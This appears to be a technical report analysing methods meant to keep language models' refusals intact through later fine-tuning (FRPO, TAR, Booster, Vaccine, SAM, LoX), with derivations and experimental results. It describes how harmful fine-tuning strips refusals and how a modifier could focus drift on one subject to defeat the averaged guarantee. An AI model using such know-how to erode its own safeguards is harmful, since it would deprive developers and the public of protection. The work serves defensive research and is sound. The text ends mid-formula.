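Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) trains a model to raise the lowest average reward that any model within a KL distance ρ of it could earn. That lowest reward has an exact formula, so the developer doesn't have to simulate any fine-tuning. In experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues, models trained this way kept more of their safety through ordinary fine-tuning than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. The theorem explains less of this result than it seems to, because its ρ measures distance over whole responses, while the drift figures put into it are per-token averages.

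### From a ball of models to one formula

Let π be the model that comes out of safety training, Q any later modification of it, and r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x, between 0 and 1. FRPO looks for the π that maximizes

$$\min_{Q}\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the minimum runs over every Q whose KL divergence from π, averaged over prompts, is at most ρ. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and π_ref is the model before safety training. The second term keeps safety training itself from moving the model too far, and β sets its strength.

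To find the minimum for a fixed π, replace the limit ρ with a price. Suppose an opponent may choose any Q but pays λ for every nat of movement. On one prompt the opponent then minimizes the expected reward plus λ times the KL divergence. Define

$$Q^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

Writing out the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)=\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\lambda\ln Z$$

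The last term does not depend on Q, and the KL term on the right is smallest, at zero, when Q = Q*. So the opponent's best move is to multiply each response's probability by exp(−r/λ), then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 0.2, this multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 0, relative to one with a reward of 1, by e⁵, or about 148.

Any Q inside the ball pays at most λρ on average. Its expected reward is therefore at least −𝔼ₓ[λ ln Z(x)] − λρ, whichever λ the developer picks, and the λ that gives the highest bound gives the exact minimum:

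$$\min_Q\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[r]\;=\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\mathbb E_x[\lambda\ln Z(x)]-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

This is the dual problem, and it replaces a search over models with a search over one number. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the equivalent result for an opponent who raises a cost. Their proof requires extreme costs to be rare enough, because otherwise the worst case is infinite at any radius. Rewards between 0 and 1 meet that condition. They also warned that there may be no practical guideline for choosing the radius. FRPO is an attempt to provide one by measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model.

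FRPO fixes λ before training. The term λρ is then a constant and drops out, which leaves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_x\Big[-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

As λ grows without limit, the first term approaches the average reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. As λ shrinks towards zero, the term approaches the reward of the worst response the model could give. A smaller λ therefore means a larger assumed radius.

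### From a radius to λ

When λ is large compared with the spread of the rewards, −λ ln Z is approximately the mean reward minus the variance divided by 2λ. The bound becomes

$$\text{mean}-\frac{\text{variance}}{2\lambda}-\lambda\rho$$

which is highest at

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{std}}{\sqrt{2\rho}},\qquad\text{where it equals}\qquad\text{mean}-\sqrt{2\rho\cdot\text{variance}}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. The variance is computed among responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts, because the opponent can change the responses but not the prompts.

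Sabbaghi and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.07 at the end of safety training. A radius of ρ = 0.02 gives λ = 0.07/√0.04 = 0.35, and a radius of 0.3 gives 0.07/√0.6 = 0.09. If the average reward is 0.95, the guaranteed average is 0.936 at the smaller radius and 0.896 at the larger one. Increasing the radius 15-fold increases the loss only 3.9-fold, because the loss grows with the square root of ρ.

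Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proved that the square root of the radius is the correct first-order scaling and derived the next term, which depends on how skewed the rewards are. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) builds a robust learning method on the first-order form alone, for small radii. Safety rewards are skewed, though, since most responses are fine and a few are very bad.

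### When failures are rare

Suppose a model fails on 1% of its responses to a harmful prompt, with a reward of 0 for a failure and 1 otherwise. The opponent raises the failure rate from 0.01 to the largest q that satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.01}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.99}\le\rho$$

The table compares the exact answer with the approximations.

| Radius, in nats | Exact worst-case failure rate | Square-root formula | With Lam's next term |
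|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 15.8% | 8.7% | 18.5% |
| 4.6 | 100% | 31% | Over 100% |

Failure becomes certain at a radius of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. This follows from the same rule as in the earlier refusal example, and Hu and Hong prove that rule in general. Better safety training raises this radius only slowly. A model that fails 0.1% of the time is certain to fail at 6.9 nats, and its worst-case failure rate at a radius of 0.3 nats is still 8.6%.

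The formula for λ is less accurate than the formula for the reward. For the model that fails 1% of the time, at a radius of 0.3, the formula gives λ = 0.13, while the exact value is 0.34. Training at 0.13 assumes an opponent who raises the failure rate to 96%, which takes 4.3 nats, about 14 times the intended radius. When failures are rare and severe, a developer can avoid this error by collecting a sample of rewards large enough to contain them and solving the dual numerically. Sabbaghi and colleagues used both the numerical solution and the formula.

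### What changes in the training algorithm

FRPO modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, eight in these experiments, and subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward. The difference A, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. FRPO uses a different weight for response i:

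$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\text{group average of }e^{-A/\lambda}}\right)$$

For very large λ this equals the advantage. At λ = 0.2 it treats good and bad surprises differently.

| Rewards in the group of eight | GRPO's weight on the odd one out | FRPO's weight at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of 1.0 and one of 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.82 |
| Seven of 0.5 and one of 1.0 | +0.44 | +0.18 |

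GRPO weights a lone failure and a lone success equally, while FRPO weights the failure 4.5 times as heavily. More of FRPO's training therefore goes toward removing occasional bad responses.

The "1 −" in the formula comes from a baseline correction. Without it, every response gets a negative weight, and in a test run the model's output collapsed into random tokens. FRPO also keeps GRPO's limit on how much an update may raise a token's probability but drops the limit on how much it may lower it, so that training can push the probability of bad responses towards zero.

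A third change corrects the bias from estimating ln Z with only eight responses. It recalculates the estimate with each response left out in turn. Training curves looked the same with and without this correction, but the model trained without it lost more safety in later fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't judge durability from the reward during training. None of the changes requires additional responses, so a run takes about as much compute as one with GRPO.

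The group size also limits how pessimistic a single update can be. In a group of eight responses, the worst one can take at most all the weight, which is eight times its normal share. This corresponds to an opponent with a KL budget of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, on that prompt. A failure that occurs 1% of the time appears in only about one group in 13, so training rarely samples the events that dominate the exact worst case.

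### Safety training on Mistral and Qwen

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neither of which initially has strong refusals, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus the average of two automatic harmfulness scores. The reward on harmless prompts was a helpfulness score, which discouraged the model from refusing everything. They tuned β so that each model ended about 0.1 nats per token from its starting point, which keeps one method from looking better merely because it moved the model further.

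They trained versions with λ between 0.05 and 5 and fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The GRPO model had the highest safety reward early in fine-tuning, as expected of a model trained only for the average, but it fell behind as KL grew. The final reward rose as λ decreased to about 0.2, then fell as λ decreased further. The best values were 0.2 and 0.5 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen.

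Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ = 0.2 for their main comparisons and noted that it lies between the formula's values of 0.09 and 0.35. This supports the formula only modestly, because the upper value is almost four times the lower and λ values of 0.1 and 0.5 also beat most of the others.

In the main comparisons, averaged over three runs, FRPO models kept higher refusal rates and gave less harmful answers than GRPO models after fine-tuning on either Alpaca or GSM8K. The GSM8K result is the cleaner test because Alpaca was also used to choose λ. The gap on GSM8K was larger for Mistral, whose safety fell sharply under both methods. FRPO also did better than GRPO across the 48 fine-tuning settings used to measure drift. Its results against other safeguards are mixed. A circuit-broken Llama-3 held up better than FRPO's Qwen model after fine-tuning on GSM8K but refused less after Alpaca.

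FRPO's model kept its refusals without resisting new training. The table gives Mistral's scores before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Test | GRPO model | FRPO model, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 48.4 → 55.5 | 48.7 → 56.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.9 → 54.1 | 55.2 → 54.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 34.4 → 38.0 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 32.3 → 24.4 | 31.1 → 24.4 |

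The penalty β matters as well as λ. When Sabbaghi and colleagues loosened the β penalty, within limits that left helpfulness intact, the resulting models kept more of their safety later. A tight penalty leaves training little room to find a more durable model, so a developer who lowers λ without checking β may see little benefit.

Later reinforcement learning for helpfulness, on 15,000 prompts, made all the Mistral models less safe. Those trained with a smaller λ kept more of their safety, while those trained with a larger λ became slightly more helpful. Between GRPO and λ = 0.2, no setting was better on both safety and helpfulness.

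Sabbaghi and colleagues also compared FRPO with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where a small change in any direction does little harm. It trains against every model within a set weight distance, rather than a set KL distance. Adding it to GRPO preserved more of the safety reward during GSM8K training than GRPO alone, but less than FRPO at λ = 0.2. They argue that a limit on weight distance allows many irrelevant changes, which fits the evidence that weight distance is a poor measure of changes in behaviour. But they ran sharpness-aware minimization only at its default radius and chose FRPO's λ from a sweep, so the size of the gap is little evidence of which distance is better to use.

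### When the assumed radius is too large

The mathematics experiment tested a wider range of radii. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve competition problems, then fine-tuned each version on 25,000 coding examples with LoRA. The radii in the table come from λ = std/√(2ρ), using the researchers' rough estimate of 0.5 for the standard deviation.

| λ | Implied radius, in nats | Accuracy before code training | Accuracy after |
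|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 73.0% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 0.008 | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 73.0% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 73.4% | 59.3% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 71.6% | 54.6% |

Every version scored between 61.2% and 62.5% on coding after fine-tuning, so the 22-point gain at λ = 2 did not come from learning less code. The gain was about 10 points smaller at the largest radius, but nominal accuracy hardly fell, so a developer would have had little warning from it.

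One likely reason is that, for a right-or-wrong reward and a small λ, the objective is close to −λ ln f, where f is the failure rate. Cutting failures from 2% to 1% then counts as much as cutting them from 50% to 25%. Training therefore concentrates on perfecting problems the model already solves almost every time, and the model learns less from harder ones.

The largest radii are also equivalent. When the model gets a problem right half the time, an adversary needs only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to make it fail every time, so radii of 3.1 and 12.5 nats describe the same adversary.

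The decline isn't steady, since accuracy was higher at λ = 0.2 than at 0.5. The three smallest values of λ also used a slightly lower learning rate, which may explain part of the drop. However, durability in the safety sweep also fell once λ went below its best value.

The best λ of 2 matches theory less closely than Sabbaghi and colleagues claim. They present it as an exact match because rewards varied about ten times as much as in safety training, where the best λ was 0.2. But they give the standard deviation of the safety rewards as about 0.07 in one place and about 0.05 in another, and ten times the lower figure is 0.5, the highest standard deviation that a reward between 0 and 1 can have. A developer can still scale λ with the standard deviation of rewards to choose where to start a sweep.

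### Whole responses and single tokens

The reward is assigned to a whole response, so the theorem's ρ is a KL divergence over whole responses. This divergence is the expected sum of the per-token divergences, as in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). Sabbaghi and colleagues put their per-token range of 0.02 to 0.3 directly into the formula for λ. This report's own calculation, which follows, checks that step for 200-token responses using their definitions and figures.

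| | 0.02 nats per token | 0.3 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole response | 4 nats | 60 nats |
| λ from the formula, with std 0.07 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Worst case for a model that fails on 1% of responses | 93% failure | Certain failure |

Both values of λ are below the smallest one in the safety sweep, where durability was already declining. Converting from λ to radius instead, λ = 0.2 gives about 0.06 nats per response, or 0.0003 per token. The theorem's guarantee at that setting therefore covers a radius about 65 times smaller than the 4 nats at the bottom of the measured range. FRPO's update averages over the tokens of each response, but the reward in the exponent is still that of the whole response, so the averaging changes the size of the update without changing the unit of ρ.

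The full 4 nats may also fall on one decisive token, such as the first word of a refusal. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured this kind of concentration in models trained for mathematical reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model's predictions had barely changed at over 83% of token positions under one recipe and over 98% under a stricter one. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the original model's answers gradually recovered the accuracy gain. Supervised fine-tuning spread its changes more widely, but these were also larger near the start of a response.

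Refusals seem to be concentrated in the same way. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes shallow safety training as changing mainly the first few tokens of a response, and proposes a method whose changes persist through the whole answer. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang and colleagues raised the scores of 50 safety-related tokens in a model without safety training, and the share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised the scores of 50 random tokens instead, the share was 35.0%. They also found that a KL penalty spread evenly over all tokens was either too weak to protect refusals or so strong that it obstructed the new task.

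### An average over prompts

FRPO's KL limit, ρ, is also averaged over prompts, so a modifier who changes the model's behavior on only a fraction h of prompts can shift it by an average of ρ/h on those prompts. One example is a limit of 0.02 nats per response, applied to a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt.

| Share of prompts that the modifier changes | KL available on them, in nats | Worst-case failure rate on them |
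|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 12% |
| 1% | 2 | 58% |
| 0.43% | 4.6 | 100% |

This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the average reward, because total failure on 0.43% of prompts lowers that average by less than half a point. But a developer may care far more about one subject, such as biological weapons, than about the average, and the guarantee allows a complete loss of refusals there. Half of FRPO's training prompts were harmful, so a modifier who leaves the model's behavior on the harmless half unchanged can use a KL distance of up to 2ρ on the harmful half.

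The two problems compound each other. At 0.02 nats per token over 200 tokens, the average budget is 4 nats, which is enough to make failure certain on 87% of prompts.

A developer could close the second gap by applying ρ to every prompt separately. The derivation is the same, except that each prompt gets its own λ, equal to that prompt's standard deviation divided by √(2ρ). Eight responses give only a rough estimate of that deviation, so the developer would probably have to sample more responses or pool similar prompts by subject.

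### What λ stands for in practice

Another limit is that the formula depends only on the rewards of the released model's responses. Two models that fail equally often on every prompt get the same guarantee, even if a small change to the weights would break only one of them. In the first section's invented example, model A refused 97% of harmful requests and model B 94%, but B held up better after fine-tuning. If each model's refusal rate is the same on every prompt, A gets the better guarantee at every KL radius short of total failure.

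By the end of safety training, the average reward was almost the same under GRPO and FRPO, and the standard deviation of the rewards hardly varied with λ. The square-root formula would therefore give all these models nearly the same guarantee, yet they lost safety at different rates. FRPO may have removed rare bad responses that barely affect the standard deviation, or its emphasis on low rewards may have made the weights harder to disturb. The published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

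The experiments support FRPO as a training recipe with one tuned setting. On two models of about 7 billion weights, with the same data and a similar distance from the starting model, FRPO preserved more safety than GRPO through two kinds of harmless supervised training. On Mistral, a smaller λ also helped under later reinforcement learning. The experiments do not establish a minimum refusal rate for every model within 0.3 nats per token. The later training data were harmless, so the results apply to customers who adapt the model and do not show how well FRPO works against an attacker.

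A developer can bring theory and practice closer by measuring ρ as the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of safety scores on each harmful prompt. The theorem still holds, because the worst model in the ball shifts probability only according to reward, and changes of style or subject no longer count towards the radius. By this measure, the mathematics training that lowered Qwen2.5-3B's refusals from 95.5% to 81.0% moved it by at least 0.14 nats, and the run that raised Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance from 0.47% to 16.66% moved it by at least 0.45. With a standard deviation of 0.07, these radii give λ of about 0.13 and 0.07. Both are much nearer to the 0.2 that worked than the values from whole-response KL, which were 0.025 and 0.006. Neither model had FRPO training, which may change how far the same fine-tuning job moves the scores, so the developer would have to repeat the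 measurement on the trained model and adjust λ if the result differs.

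## Training against simulated fine-tuning and perturbed weights

FRPO doesn't need to produce a modified model, because the worst case inside a KL ball has a formula. Methods without such a formula briefly fine-tune a copy of the model during training, or perturb its weights or activations, and train the model to stay safe despite the change. The radius may be set by the number of steps, the length of one step or the size of the perturbation.

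### Fine-tuning inside the training loop

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop fine-tunes the current model on harmful material for 64 steps. The outer loop measures the model's safety at several points during this attack and updates the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. A second term in the loss keeps the model's general ability close to where it started. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the result of 64 optimizer steps would take too much compute, so TAR treats the attack's weight change as a fixed offset. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

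In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 outer steps to resist relearning hazardous knowledge. They then ran up to 26 attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | General accuracy, undefended → TAR |
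|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The average loss of general accuracy, 10.6 points, is large, but tuning can recover part of it. When the researchers cut the weight on the tamper-resistance term from 4 to 1, the biology model regained 7.8 points, and hazardous knowledge after the attacks rose only from 35.2% to 39.9%.

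The number of inner steps in the simulated attack acts as the radius. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. More inner steps kept the attacker's loss high for longer. With 64 inner steps, protection held consistently for 500 steps, about eight times the length of the simulated attack. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, whether it held depended on the order of the attacker's data. The paper's first release did not show this because a software bug made the test attacks reuse data orders from training.

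Lengthening the inner loop is expensive because the developer repeats it at every outer step. At the earlier estimate of two cents a step, 750 attacks of 64 steps cost about $960, and 750 attacks of 10,000 steps would cost $150,000. An attacker pays $200 to run 10,000 steps once. If the eightfold margin held at that scale, which nobody has shown, the developer could simulate 750 attacks of 1,250 steps instead, for about $19,000.

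TAR did much less for refusals. After five attacks, most of them about 170 steps long, adversarially worded harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Before any attack, the prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer who used TAR to make refusals durable would therefore have given up a good deal of safety and quality at release to reduce the prompts' success rate after an attack by less than nine percentage points.

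Evidence conflicts on whether TAR models remain easy to fine-tune. In Tamirisa and colleagues' test, training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous knowledge by only two points. But that test used a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated biology attacks. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a TAR model's helpfulness collapsed after fine-tuning, so customers may find such a model hard to adapt to ordinary tasks.

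### A single simulated step

Simulating one harmful step is much cheaper than simulating 64. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, trained a model to minimize

$$f(\theta)+c\left[h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-s\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

Here f is the loss on examples of refusals, h is the loss on examples of harmful answers, and ∇h is the gradient of h. The bracket measures how much better the model would get at harmful answers after one step of length s in the direction that most helps an attacker, so s acts as the radius. Training keeps that improvement small, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Each update needs three gradients instead of one, which lengthened safety training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours.

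The researchers tried different step lengths on Llama-2-7B. They then fine-tuned each version on 900 sentiment classification examples and 100 harmful ones.

| Step length s | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 31.8% | 93.35% |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 92.78% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 93.23% |
| 0.5 | 72.4% | 92.66% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 89.11% |

At s = 0.5, the defended model gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the undefended one, but its task accuracy barely reflected this. A longer step also strengthens the penalty, since the bracket is roughly s‖∇h‖ for short steps. A separate sweep of c helps distinguish the two effects. The harmful share was 23.4% with s = 0.1 and c = 50, where sc = 5, but 72.4% with s = 0.5 and c = 5, where sc is only 2.5. Step length therefore seems to matter apart from its effect on the penalty's strength.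 Huang and colleagues suggest that too long a step no longer resembles a real harmful update.

Simulating one short fine-tuning step during training protected the model through far more steps of real fine-tuning. The customer's fine-tuning job made 20 passes through its data in batches of 10, so a job with 1,000 examples took 2,000 steps.

| Customer's examples | Steps | Harmful answers, undefended | Harmful answers, Booster |
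|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

Booster hardly reduced later trainability. Task accuracy was slightly higher with it than without it on three of the four customer tasks tested, and half a point lower on the fourth. The researchers did not report whether the model refused more harmless requests. Protection varied by task, and on a set of general instructions, again with 10% harmful examples, Booster lowered the harmful share only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

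### Perturbed activations

Earlier in 2024, the same group had tried disturbing the model's activations instead of its weights. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data changes a model's activations on the prompts used in safety training, and that more harmful data changes them further. Vaccine adds a disturbance to the output of every attention layer during safety training and teaches the model to refuse despite it. If g_l is the slope of the safety loss with respect to layer l's output, the disturbance to that layer is

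$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|(g_1,\dots,g_L)\|}$$

The disturbance added during training is the most damaging one of total size ρ if the loss is linear near the current activations. Finding it takes an extra pass through the model, so each training step takes about twice as long. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with values of ρ spanning a thousandfold range, then fine-tuned each resulting model on sentiment data containing 10% harmful examples.

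| ρ | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

Raising ρ from 1 to 10 cut harmful answers by 10.2 points and task accuracy by 5.4. The tradeoff was worse at higher ρ. Going from 1 to 5 cut harmful answers by 8.2 points and accuracy by 1.6, while going from 5 to 10 cut harmful answers by only 2.0 points and accuracy by 3.8. With 500 test prompts, each harmful-answer rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable, but the overall decline is probably real.

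None of these models was safe in absolute terms. A Vaccine model from the same paper gave harmful answers to 43.8% of the test prompts before any customer fine-tuned it. So the sweep is better evidence about how ρ trades safety against accuracy than about how to keep a well-trained model safe.

Perturbing activations and perturbing weights might complement each other. *Booster* included an early test of the combination, using only 500 refusal examples for safety training. On average across five customer dataset sizes, 62.1% of answers were harmful with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. Task accuracy was 0.7 points lower with both than with Booster alone.

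A hybrid of the two methods adds little to this. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, merged them into one training step, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. They varied the activation radius and scored the answers with an automatic moderation service, where lower scores mean safer content.

| ρ | Refusals after the attack | Answers flagged as harmful | Moderation score |
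|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 0.340 |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 0.352 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 0.329 |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 0.221 |

The largest radius gave the safest content but did not preserve more refusals. In a separate comparison, Booster alone kept 50% of refusals, Vaccine alone 30% and the hybrid 20%. Akram and colleagues cautiously suggest from this that disturbing activations makes answers less harmful, while resisting harmful weight updates preserves refusals. But they tested only ten prompts, so a single answer moves the refusal rate by ten points, and they ran each setting once. When they repeated the hybrid run with identical settings, it kept 40% of refusals instead of 20%. They also set the strength of the Booster term to 0.001, compared with the original default of 5, so the hybrid may have contained very little of Booster. They did not measure accuracy on a customer's task, so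 any loss of accuracy from the larger radius is unknown.

### Flatter weights from pretraining

A developer can also disturb the weights long before safety training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Sabbaghi and colleagues compared with FRPO, minimizes the highest loss within a weight distance ρ:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied SAM to the ordinary pretraining loss on web text. They chose ρ = 0.05 in small preliminary experiments and did not publish a sweep over ρ, so their results cover only one radius and give no guidance on choosing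 another.

A model can appear to forget less because it has learned less of the new task, so the researchers fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared forgetting at the same loss on the new task. For a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code, the loss on text like its pretraining data rose by 0.1 with SAM pretraining and by 0.5 with standard pretraining.

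They then used SAM to train OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, for only 50 billion more. Compared with the standard recipe, the model lost 31% less general ability after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. SAM made no improvement when the fine-tuning data was a collection of music texts. It roughly doubles the compute for each step, but 50 billion tokens are only about 1.2% of this model's training. Nominal performance fell slightly, with an average score of 42.9 on ten benchmarks instead of 43.2.

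SAM also reduced the damage from quantization, a downstream modification that stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. At 4 bits, the standard model's average score fell from 43.2 to 38.9, while the SAM model scored 40.6, which is 40% less damage measured from 43.2. Most of the difference comes from the GSM8K mathematics problems, on which the standard model fell to 21.6% and the SAM model to 35.2%. On the other nine benchmarks combined, SAM reduced the damage by about 17%.

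The radius of 0.05 is tiny next to these modifications. At a learning rate of 0.00002, within the range Watts and colleagues used for fine-tuning, a full-sized Adam step on 1 billion weights covers up to 0.00002 × √1,000,000,000, or about 0.63. That is more than twelve times the radius, and fine-tuning takes many such steps. The protection therefore can't depend on the assumed set containing the customer's modification. Measurements on the 60-million-weight models showed that SAM lowered the curvature of the loss along the directions that fine-tuning later took, and that the models stayed less sensitive well beyond 0.05, which may explain the protection.

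These experiments measured general ability, and none of them trained a model to refuse or tested whether it kept refusing. Safety training comes after pretraining and may move the model to weights where refusals are fragile again, however flat the loss on web text is.

### Moving further in the safe direction

Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) involves no simulated attack and no further training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start from two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after it, and take the difference Δ between their weights. They split each matrix's difference into simple components ordered by size. For Llama-2-7B, the six largest components in each matrix were enough to reproduce the trained model's safety. LoX adds an extra helping of those components:

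$$W_{\text{released}}=W_{\text{before}}+\Delta+\gamma\,P_k(\Delta)$$

P_k(Δ) is the part of the change in the k main directions, and γ is the extrapolation factor. With γ = 1.25, the change in those directions becomes 2.25 times as large. The idea fits the finding by Yang, Zhang and colleagues that Llama-2-7B stayed safe when they moved it a long way along the direction of its safety training. If the model is close to the edge of the region where it stays safe, moving it inwards leaves more room for later changes.

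The results for Llama-2-7B, with γ = 1.25, show how often harmful requests succeeded after later training.

| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| A purely harmful dataset | 63% | 9% |
| A dataset that makes the model adopt an obedient persona | 84.3% | 42.3% |

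After the GSM8K run, math accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, so the model remained easy to adapt. Longer training and higher learning rates weakened the protection. Among the Dolly runs, the most helpful model with LoX complied with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 60% for the most helpful model without it. LoX no longer helped at the highest learning rate tried on GSM8K.

The right extrapolation factor, γ, depends on the model. Perin and colleagues gave Mistral-7B safety training on either 22,500 or 65,600 examples. The version trained on 22,500 worked with γ = 1.25, but the other produced nonsense at that value, so they had to cut γ to 0.5. One likely reason is that the extra safety training had already changed the model more, so the same γ moved it further. With γ = 0.5, LoX lowered this version's compliance with harmful requests from 22% to 10% after fine-tuning on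 GSM8K, but only from 69% to 66% after Alpaca. For a Llama model with only 22,500 examples of safety training, LoX instead raised compliance after fine-tuning on the persona dataset from 69.3% to 81.3%.

### Radii that cannot be compared

| Method | Setting that acts as the radius | Value used | What happened at larger values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Number of simulated fine-tuning steps | 64 | Longest protection at 64, the most tried |
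| Booster | Length of one step in the trained weights | 0.1 | More harmful answers than with no defence at 0.5 |
| Vaccine | Size of the change in activations | 0.01 to 10 | Lower accuracy on the customer's task |
| SAM | Distance between weights | 0.05 | No published sweep |
| LoX | Multiple of the main safety-training changes | 1.25, or 0.5 for one model | Nonsensical output |

TAR's value of 64 counts steps and Vaccine's number measures activations, so comparing them does not show which assumed set is larger. Even radii in the same unit may not be comparable. Booster and SAM both measure distance between weights, but Booster's experiments trained only a LoRA adapter, while SAM's trained the whole model. LoX's factor describes how far the developer moved the model. It does not limit what a customer or attacker does, so it does not define an assumed set.

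The same symbol can also mean different things in different papers. Vaccine's ρ limits the total disturbance across all layers, while Akram and colleagues' formula applies ρ to each layer separately. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so their ρ = 2 allows a total disturbance of 2 × √32, or about 11.3, which is larger than the top value in the original sweep. A developer who copied a radius from one paper into the other's code could be wrong by a factor of more than five.

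A developer can compare the methods by fine-tuning each finished model on the same jobs and measuring how large the KL divergence on harmful prompts is when the model stops refusing. None of these papers reports that figure.

### When the search is too weak

A training radius is of little use if the inner search misses the dangerous modifications within it. Suppose the safety loss is linear near the current weights, with gradient g. A perturbation of length ρ at an angle φ to the gradient raises the loss by ρ‖g‖cos φ, the same amount as the worst perturbation of length ρ cos φ. If the search finds only directions with a cosine of 0.1, the model is trained against damage that a competent attacker could do within a tenth of the stated radius.

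Where curvature matters more than slope, the real radius is

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\kappa/\lambda_{\max}}$$

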